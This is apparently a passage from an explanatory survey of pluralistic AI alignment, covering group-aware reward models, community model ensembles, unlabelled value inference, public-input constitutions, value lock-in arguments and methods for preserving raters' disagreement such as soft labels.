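Reinforcement learning normally uses one reward model for everyone. Chakraborty and colleagues proposed an alternative in 2024, called MaxMin-RLHF. It sorts raters into groups with similar preferences and trains a reward model for each. It then trains the language model to raise the score of whichever group is worst off. In simplified form, training maximizes

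min over groups g of E[r_g(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where r_g is the reward model for group g and the second term is the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model.

Invented scores for the question about car-free streets can illustrate the effect. Suppose one group makes up 70% of the raters and the other 30%.

| Answer | Larger group's score | Smaller group's score | Weighted average | Lower of the two scores |
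|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expand broadly | 10 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Expand with exemptions | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Keep current access | 0 | 10 | 3 | 0 |

If we ignore the penalty, a model that maximizes the average score recommends a broad expansion, which is worthless to the smaller group, while one that maximizes the lower score recommends exemptions.

This calculation requires the two groups' scores to be on the same scale, and people's choices between answers cannot guarantee that. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score from the smaller group would not change the choices it predicts for that group. But the group's scores would become 10, 16 and 20, and a broad expansion would then have the highest minimum. Developers therefore have to choose a common scale, and that choice affects whose preferences prevail.

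The method also produces a single compromise answer for everyone. It stops the model from ignoring a minority but does not let a user hear the minority's own answer. Developers can provide that answer by using personalized reward models, which score answers for a particular user or group. Wu and Bodhwani warn that satisfying individual users does not show that a model represents the disagreements in a population.

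### Combining models of different communities

Modular Pluralism, which Feng and colleagues introduced in 2024, keeps perspectives in separate models. Developers fine-tune several smaller models on text from different communities, and a general model draws on their output in a way that depends on the aim:

- For an Overton answer, every community model comments on the question, and another model merges the comments into one reply.
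- For a steered answer, the general model uses the comment that best fits the requested perspective.
- For a distribution, the system calculates answer probabilities for each community and averages them, giving each community a chosen weight.

A developer can add a model for a missing community without retraining the others. But the merged reply depends on the model that writes it, which may drop an unfamiliar argument or restate it in more familiar terms. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) criticizes the need for a separate summary model and instead trains a single small model to present several perspectives. This system is simpler, but its perspectives are back in shared parameters, where they are harder to inspect or replace one at a time.

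### Drawing out value profiles without labels

A pretrained model may already contain enough information about a group to describe its values. Mahbub and colleagues tried to extract this information with internal coherence maximization (ICM), which needs no survey answers from the group. The method assumes that a group's opinions are related, so its view on inequality, for example, helps predict its view on taxes.

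ICM starts by assigning random answers to a set of questions for a group, such as Nigerians. A base model then calculates how well each answer fits with all the others:

coherence = Σ log P(answer i | all the other answers).

The software repeatedly proposes changing an answer. It keeps any change that raises the score and sometimes keeps one that lowers it, so that the search does not get stuck. In the standard version, the chance of keeping a change that lowers the score by Δ is e^(−Δ/T), where T is a temperature that falls during the search. With Δ = 2, that chance is 82% at the starting temperature of 10 and 14% once T has fallen to 1. The search runs from several random starting points and keeps the most coherent set of answers. Developers put those questions and answers into the prompt of a post-trained model as examples of the group's values.

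With Llama 3.1 70B, the inferred examples worked about as well as examples labelled with the group's real answers.

| Test | Inferred examples | Real examples |
|---|---|---|
| Majority opinions in 13 countries | 71.7% | 71.2% |
| Majority opinions of US political groups | 81.9% | 81.0% |
| Preferred styles of answer | 78.7% | 79.2% |
| Written answers on US politics (score out of 5) | 4.29 | 4.44 |

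To test whether coherence mattered, the researchers randomly changed the inferred answers so that just as many were correct but the answers fit together less well. Accuracy fell by about eight points on both sets of opinion questions. On the national questions, the model did no better with these examples than with none.

ICM brought no significant gain for Nigeria, Russia or American political independents, and it made the results for Brazil worse. A small OLMo model did worse with ICM examples than with no examples on three of the four tests. ICM can recover only what the base model learned about a group, and much of the text about Nigerians may not come from Nigerians.

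Using a few real survey answers can improve accuracy. For the three countries with the lowest scores, Mahbub and colleagues replaced four inferred answers with survey answers, choosing the questions on which the model was least certain. Accuracy for Nigeria reached 70%, compared with 42% when they chose the questions at random. They used a single random seed and picked the countries because of their low scores, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

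### The risk of caricature

Searching for the most predictable combination of opinions may produce a profile that is coherent but unrealistic, because people hold combinations of opinions that are hard to predict from one another. This may be why ICM helped with Democrats and Republicans but not with independents, whose views fit together less neatly. The tests could not detect this kind of caricature, because the opinion questions only checked whether the model gave each group's most common answer, so a model that treated a 51% majority as unanimous would have received full marks.

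PLURAL's human evaluation has a similar weakness. Evaluators chose which reply was more typical of a country, so an exaggerated reply could win. One Indian evaluator described a model's suggestion to plan a family reunion in a WhatsApp group as "quintessentially Indian". That may be accurate, but it would be a poor assumption about every Indian user. A Japanese evaluator said that Japanese society emphasizes harmony but that they personally cared more about individual expression.

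Wu and Bodhwani warn that a model given a demographic label can rely on stereotypes. A better test would compare the spread of the model's answers with the spread of answers within the group, as Ziaei did using the World Values Survey.

### Public input into written principles

Companies can also ask the public which principles a model should follow. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organization, invited about 1,000 American adults to help write rules for a chatbot. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) describes them as roughly representative by age, gender, income and region. Participants voted on proposed rules or added their own through Polis, an online platform for finding patterns of agreement.

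The organizers turned statements with broad support into a constitution, and Anthropic trained an experimental model on it. That model showed less social bias on a standard test than one trained on the company's own principles, and the two performed about equally well in mathematics and language understanding. Anthropic kept its own constitution but later added a principle from the exercise, on accessibility for people with disabilities.

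For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI consulted a more international group of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. About a third lived in the United States, and all had to be able to read English. Each person ranked four possible replies to between 5 and 20 prompts chosen by OpenAI, rather than reviewing its Model Spec directly. A reasoning model then ranked the same replies according to the Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

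The 80% figure partly reflects the model that did the ranking. OpenAI acknowledges that this model had already learned from human preference data, which probably affected how it interpreted the Spec. Participants also could not raise issues that the prompts left out.

OpenAI's researchers and a reasoning model turned the disagreements into proposed changes. The company adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest after an internal review that also considered safety policy and practical limits. It did not ask the participants whether the final proposals reflected what they meant. The adopted changes altered the Spec's wording, but the post reports no test of how the new wording affected a model's behaviour.

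Anthropic's public constitution drew mainly on statements with broad support, and OpenAI focused on preferences that participants shared. These exercises give more people a say in a model's defaults, but focusing on agreement leaves out the disputes that pluralistic alignment is supposed to represent. OpenAI says future work could define several sets of defaults for different value systems.

Anthropic has more recently consulted other groups. In May 2026, it announced discussions with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups (*Widening the conversation on frontier AI*, 2026). It also asked 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries what they wanted from AI, according to its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026). Many wanted more time for life outside work, but the question was about their hopes for AI and did not let them vote on its principles.

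*Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026, remains a company document. People outside the company and several Claude models contributed to it, but it describes itself as "the final authority on our vision for Claude".

Consulting religious groups raises the problem of representation again. According to Fortune, an anthropologist warned that using religion to guide AI can favour certain traditions and distort others. The choice of representatives also matters within a tradition, since a scholar or cleric may describe its teachings accurately while many followers live differently.

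## When convergence is harmful, and design practices that question built-in assumptions

Pluralistic alignment treats differences of opinion as worth preserving. They often are, but few people want a chatbot to preserve disagreement about whether the Earth is flat. Developers therefore have to judge which disagreements to preserve, and they need ways to reverse their choices if they judge wrongly.

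### The case against convergence

Large majorities have held moral views that later generations rejected, such as the acceptance of slavery. A model that spreads today's majority view could therefore spread a mistake. In the 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, the philosopher William MacAskill raised the possibility that such mistakes could become permanent. He developed the argument in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research organization that studies the long-term effects of AI. The essay concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people.

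MacAskill adopts a definition of global value lock-in by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. Before lock-in, powerful actors might come to hold many different values. Afterwards, they all hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to adopt any others. By this definition, rulers who could change their values but never do still count as locked in.

A government without serious rivals could train an AGI to enforce a constitution, give it control of military and police robots, and store copies in several places. It could also periodically run the original version to check that later versions still followed the constitution. Lock-in could also happen without a dictator. Moral views may change partly because young people do not fully inherit their parents' values. If people could choose the preferences of new AI systems, and eventually of their children, they might remove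 this source of change.

MacAskill argues that a society could stop changing even though none ever has, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably until it settles. He suggests that leaders who are secure for 10 years could use that time to secure their position for the next 20, then the next 40, and so on.

This works only if their risk of losing power keeps falling. With a 10% risk in every period, they would keep power for ten periods 35% of the time and for 50 periods only 0.5% of the time. If the risk started at 10% and halved each period, they would have about an 81% chance of never losing power. MacAskill expects advanced AI to reduce such risks by improving forecasts and preventing rebellions, but he doesn't estimate in the essay how quickly the risks would fall.

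Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) offers explanations for the spread of liberal values that don't depend on those values being right. Liberal countries may have happened to industrialize first and win major wars, or industrial economies may reward liberal attitudes. Groups also face pressure to conform. The Mormon Church, for example, gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government. Industrial societies have moved towards self-expression values, and language models lean the same way, but that agreement doesn't show that either has moved towards the truth.

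Moral progress has also depended on people protesting against their own treatment. Chickens cannot do this, and neither could a future AI system trained never to complain. Consulting more people about a model's principles would not give either a say.

Disagreement can reveal factual mistakes too. Suppose five people each answer questions correctly 80% of the time. The majority is right 94% of the time if their errors are independent, but only 80% if they all make the same errors. Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025) argue in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* that people from different backgrounds are less likely to share errors. They add that people who expect disagreement give more reasons and examine opposing claims more carefully.

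Convergence can also wrong the people it excludes. *Equity Bias* (Lockwood, 2026) applies the philosopher Miranda Fricker's idea of epistemic injustice, which means harming people in their capacity as knowers. In one form, listeners believe someone less because of prejudice, as when a court trusts a professor over a manual labourer. In another, a society lacks the concepts people need to explain their experiences. In the 1960s, women who faced sexual harassment at work had no common term for it, so others often misunderstood or dismissed them.

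### The case for some convergence

People need some shared facts to have a useful argument about values. *Convergence and Compromise* points out that two people may disagree about legalizing euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. Better evidence could then lead them to agree without either adopting the other's values.

People with very different worldviews also agree on the value of health, wealth and autonomy, which could provide a basis for common defaults. But the essay warns that this agreement may not last, because these goods are useful for many different goals. It compares people reflecting on morality to walkers who leave the same spot in different directions. The walkers are close together after 10 metres but may be far apart after 100 miles.

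A chatbot that treated every moral view as equally acceptable could cause serious harm. Lockwood rejects the idea of a neutral AI system but would still keep society's condemnation of human trafficking. Basic rights matter most to people whom a majority would otherwise overrule.

Attempts to represent a culture can also reproduce its prejudices, as some replies in Agarwal and colleagues' PLURAL dataset do. If a chatbot told a woman that men have more right to jobs because that is her country's view, it would be siding with some people in her country against others, possibly including her.

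Keeping moral questions open also favors some values over others. MacAskill hopes that "open-minded, ecumenical, and morally exploratory" values will guide the future. Schliesser (2023), in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6*, objects that accepting deep moral pluralism also means tolerating people who are closed-minded and morally cautious. *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill*, a review of MacAskill's book, says that future generations may come to regret openness, but still considers it the most prudent choice.

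### A factual question and a moral one

Some parents ask whether the MMR vaccine, which protects against measles, mumps and rubella, causes autism. Large studies in several countries have found no link. A chatbot that gave both answers equal space would mislead parents and might leave children unprotected. Scientists should remain free to challenge the finding, and a chatbot can explain why some people distrust it, but neither requires the chatbot to present the question as unsettled. Fazelpour and Fleisher similarly argue that equal space suits views with equally good support, but gives outlying views too much weight where a consensus is justified.

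Even a justified consensus may not apply to everyone. Lockwood cites diagnostic tools that misdiagnosed women with liver disease twice as often as men, because most of the training cases were male. Doctors could correctly agree that such a tool is accurate on average and still miss its failures among women.

The cases for and against convergence both have some force on whether parents should choose their adult daughter's husband. The case for convergence supports a firm rule that she must be free to refuse. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights requires the free and full consent of both spouses, and forced marriage would harm her even if most survey respondents favoured it.

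The case against convergence applies to questions beyond consent. Parents can introduce possible partners and give advice while leaving the decision to their daughter. A chatbot that treats all parental involvement as oppression goes beyond the rule about consent and promotes a particular ideal of individual choice. Recent models' marriage advice already leans in that direction.

In both cases, a developer can give a firm answer now without making it permanent. The lock-in argument is mainly a reason to let later developers see the reasons for an answer and change it if they find a mistake.

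### When suppressing disagreement is a fault

Fazelpour and Fleisher use the term "perspectival homogenization" for the unjustified suppression of disagreement while people design, evaluate or align an AI system. The term applies to how a single system is developed, so systems affected by it need not resemble each other. For example, two content filters could each ignore a different minority and make different mistakes.

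A team can exclude a view completely or weaken its influence. Suppose five people rate the harm in a post from 0 to 10. Four give it a 2, while the fifth recognizes a coded insult and gives it a 9. Under a majority vote, the post gets a 2 and the fifth rating is discarded. If the team averages the ratings instead, the post gets a 3.4, so the fifth rating has some influence, but the score doesn't show that anyone saw serious harm.

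The framework starts by identifying when disagreement is likely to be useful. Fazelpour and Fleisher expect it to help with any task that is complex, uncertain or dependent on particular experience, whereas many AI researchers treat it as noise unless the question is subjective. For example, one safety tester might know of a public dataset that someone could combine with a model's answer to expose private information. If the other testers don't know about the dataset, a majority vote will discard the warning. Differences in background are less likely to matter for routine tasks.

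Developers deciding whose views to keep should not treat group membership as expertise. Fazelpour and Fleisher draw on standpoint theory, a branch of feminist philosophy which holds that people gain special insight into oppression by examining and resisting it together, not simply by belonging to an oppressed group. A team that recruits more raters from a minority might therefore still miss the insight it was looking for. They recommend partnerships with community leaders, civil society organizations and advocacy groups, although these leaders and groups may not speak for everyone they represent.

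The records should include each rater's judgement and reasons, and how the team chose the raters. Reasons help a team distinguish a careless answer from a valuable warning. They also show whether people reached the same conclusion from different evidence, which would make it more convincing. But even detailed records are of little use if the team never recruited anyone likely to notice the problem.

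The framework gives no threshold for deciding which disagreements are relevant, so two careful teams could use it and keep different views. Much of its support comes from research on how groups of people reason rather than from trials with AI developers.

### Four orientations for a counselling chatbot

Recording disagreement among raters does not help if they all share an assumption or cannot express an objection. Haghighi and colleagues therefore propose four orientations for finding assumptions about ontology: pluralism, groundedness, liveliness and enactment. They want to prevent what they call ontological harm, which occurs when a system narrows the ways of living that people consider possible.

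The designers of a chatbot for bereaved people might assume that healing happens within one person. The chatbot would ask about the user's sleep and mood, suggest breathing exercises and keeping a diary, and measure success by the score on a symptom questionnaire. The table applies each orientation to this invented design.

| Orientation | Question | Change to the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Pluralism | Does the design allow several ways of understanding reality, or only one? | Let users choose support for grieving alone, with family, in a community or through a spiritual practice |
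| Groundedness | Does it represent specific people and situations, or broad categories? | Replace a general "traditional healing" option with practices that particular local groups have described and agreed to share |
| Liveliness | Does it treat people's understanding as something that develops? | Ask about the user's choice again after a few weeks instead of storing it as a permanent profile |
| Enactment | Does the system do what its designers intended? | Check whether advice throughout the conversation, and the measure of success, include other people |

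Enactment matters because a designer could add a welcome message about different cultures and leave everything else unchanged. Haghighi and colleagues saw that the old chatbots similarly acknowledged other ontologies without using them. Developers could also undermine the new options by keeping only changes that improve the symptom score. They may, for example, remove a group ritual that users value but that does not improve their sleep.

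The paper's example of groundedness is *Not the Only One*, a chatbot that the artist Stephanie Dinkins trained on oral histories from her family. It represents particular people, but Dinkins says talking to it can be like talking to a two-year-old. A system that limited could not safely counsel someone in crisis. Some communities also refuse to let their knowledge be turned into data, so a chatbot might do better to refer a user to a local person than to imitate one.

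Family or community support should not be the default for every user, because a user's relatives may be the source of the distress. Some protections, including urgent help for anyone at risk of suicide, should not depend on the user's choices. Haghighi and colleagues raised the idea of communal healing but didn't build or test such a system.

### Steps that keep choices reversible

The makers of the counselling chatbot could prepare for mistakes at each stage of development. When they collect text, they could keep the unfiltered version with the filter's code, settings and purpose. If they later found that the filter had removed prayers, they could rerun it with different settings. Storage need not cost much. At four bytes per token, the 9-trillion-token pool for Olmo 3 would take about 36 terabytes, which fits on a few hard drives. Retraining the model on the recovered text would cost far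 more.

Keeping raw data can conflict with consent. A team that honours website owners' opt-outs, as the Apertus team did, also needs a way to delete those owners' pages from its archive, so some filtering decisions should not be reversible.

When designing its categories, the team could record each one it rejects, who proposed it, why it was rejected and what would justify reconsidering it. For example, the team might drop "duties to the dead" from its list of concerns because few test users mentioned it. A later team working with another community could find the category in the record and restore it. In Mushkani's public-space project, a record of how participants' concepts became six criteria would let participants challenge those criteria.

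In post-training, the team could keep every rater's choice and add an option to reject all the answers. Haghighi and colleagues point out that ordinary preference comparisons limit raters to a fixed set of replies, which may all share an assumption. A method called DITTO instead lets users write the reply they want, but Haghighi and colleagues doubt that a model could reliably learn subtle differences in ontology from such examples.

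The team could number and date each version of its written principles, record the reasons and objections, and set a date for the next review. With a fixed date, the team would have to reconsider a rule even if nobody had complained. But the same people reviewing the same evidence will probably keep the rule. Lockwood proposes a three-stage process that ends in "ongoing accountability" and lets affected communities challenge whose knowledge a system uses.

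Before release, the team could report test results separately for questions people agree on and questions they disagree on. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) describes ChaosNLI, a language test with 100 human judgements for each example. Models were almost perfectly accurate on examples where people agreed but no better than chance where they disagreed. A single average would have hidden this difference. After release, the team could keep the previous version available and add users' objections to the log of rejected categories.

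### Experiments on keeping raters' disagreement

Researchers have tested ways of keeping raters' disagreement, mostly in classifiers that label text. A common method replaces the majority's label with a "soft label", which records the share of raters who chose each option. Training then minimizes

loss = −Σ q(k) · log p(k),

where q(k) is the share of raters who chose label k and p(k) is the model's probability for it. If two of three raters call a post hateful and the third calls it offensive, the loss is lowest when the model gives those labels probabilities of 67% and 33%. With a majority label, training pushes the probability of "hateful" towards 100%.

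*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that the full spread of judgements is the correct target when people systematically disagree. It reports that soft labels make a model's confidence more realistic and reduce overfitting, where a model learns quirks of the training examples that do not apply elsewhere.

The effect of preserving annotators' disagreement depends on the task and the measure. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) tested models that look for arguments with unstated parts. A model trained on soft labels, which preserve disagreement, found 71% of the implicit cases, compared with 61% for a model trained without them. The two models also used different training objectives, so the soft labels may not explain the whole gain.

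*Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (2026) found that majority-style labels gave the best classification scores, but soft labels could produce probabilities that better matched the raters' uncertainty. A team that chose its method only by the usual classification score would therefore have discarded the raters' disagreement.

*What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) studied sexism in Arabic comments. Training models on soft labels or individual raters' labels had more effect on which comments they matched people on than on how closely they matched people overall. Models trained on soft labels were only slightly better than a simple word-frequency model at identifying disputed comments. Asking language models to estimate the raters' vote or imitate particular raters did not consistently help either.

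Training a separate model for each rater is also often impractical, according to *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026), which cites a dataset with more than 8,000 contributors. The paper tests grouping raters who tend to agree. But simpler methods may be enough. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* cites a large 2025 comparison in which soft labels, and treating each person's judgement as a separate training example, outperformed more complex methods.

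Keeping the original judgements also lets others reconsider a dataset. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) reused HateXplain, a 2021 collection of 20,148 posts, each labelled by three crowdworkers. Because the individual labels were still available, the researchers could train models on majority labels, soft labels and the choices of individual raters. But every rater had to choose between "hate speech", "offensive" and "normal", so the saved labels cannot show whether a rater would have preferred a different category.

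### Evidence and costs

The experiments show that keeping disagreement is practical and sometimes improves a classifier, but they do not test whether it prevents lock-in. Pouget and colleagues' image experiments also provide some evidence for rerunning filters. Anthropic and OpenAI have revised their published principles, which shows that companies can change them, but it does not show that a scheduled review would lead to better ones. The four orientations and Fazelpour and Fleisher's framework are still proposals, and the expected benefit of logging rejected categories has not been measured.

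These practices can make a system less consistent. A chatbot might give different advice to two users with similar problems, or change its answer after its developers revise a principle. Some differences would reflect what the users asked for, and others would be errors. To tell them apart, testers would need records of each user's choices and the version of the principles in use.

Design practices that question built-in assumptions can also make a system harder to use. Haghighi and colleagues received a response from GPT-4 that explaining the ontology behind every answer might complicate the experience for the public. They objected that this treats unfamiliar views as a nuisance. Still, a grieving person may not want to answer a series of questions about the nature of healing. The counselling chatbot could ask one short question at first and offer more choices later.

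Asking raters for reasons takes time. If three people each spend 30 seconds judging each of 10,000 pairs of answers, the work takes 250 hours. If writing a reason raises the time per judgment to two minutes, the work takes 1,000 hours. A team could ask for reasons only when the raters disagree. If they disagree on 30% of the pairs, the total falls to 475 hours, but the team would miss assumptions that all three raters share.
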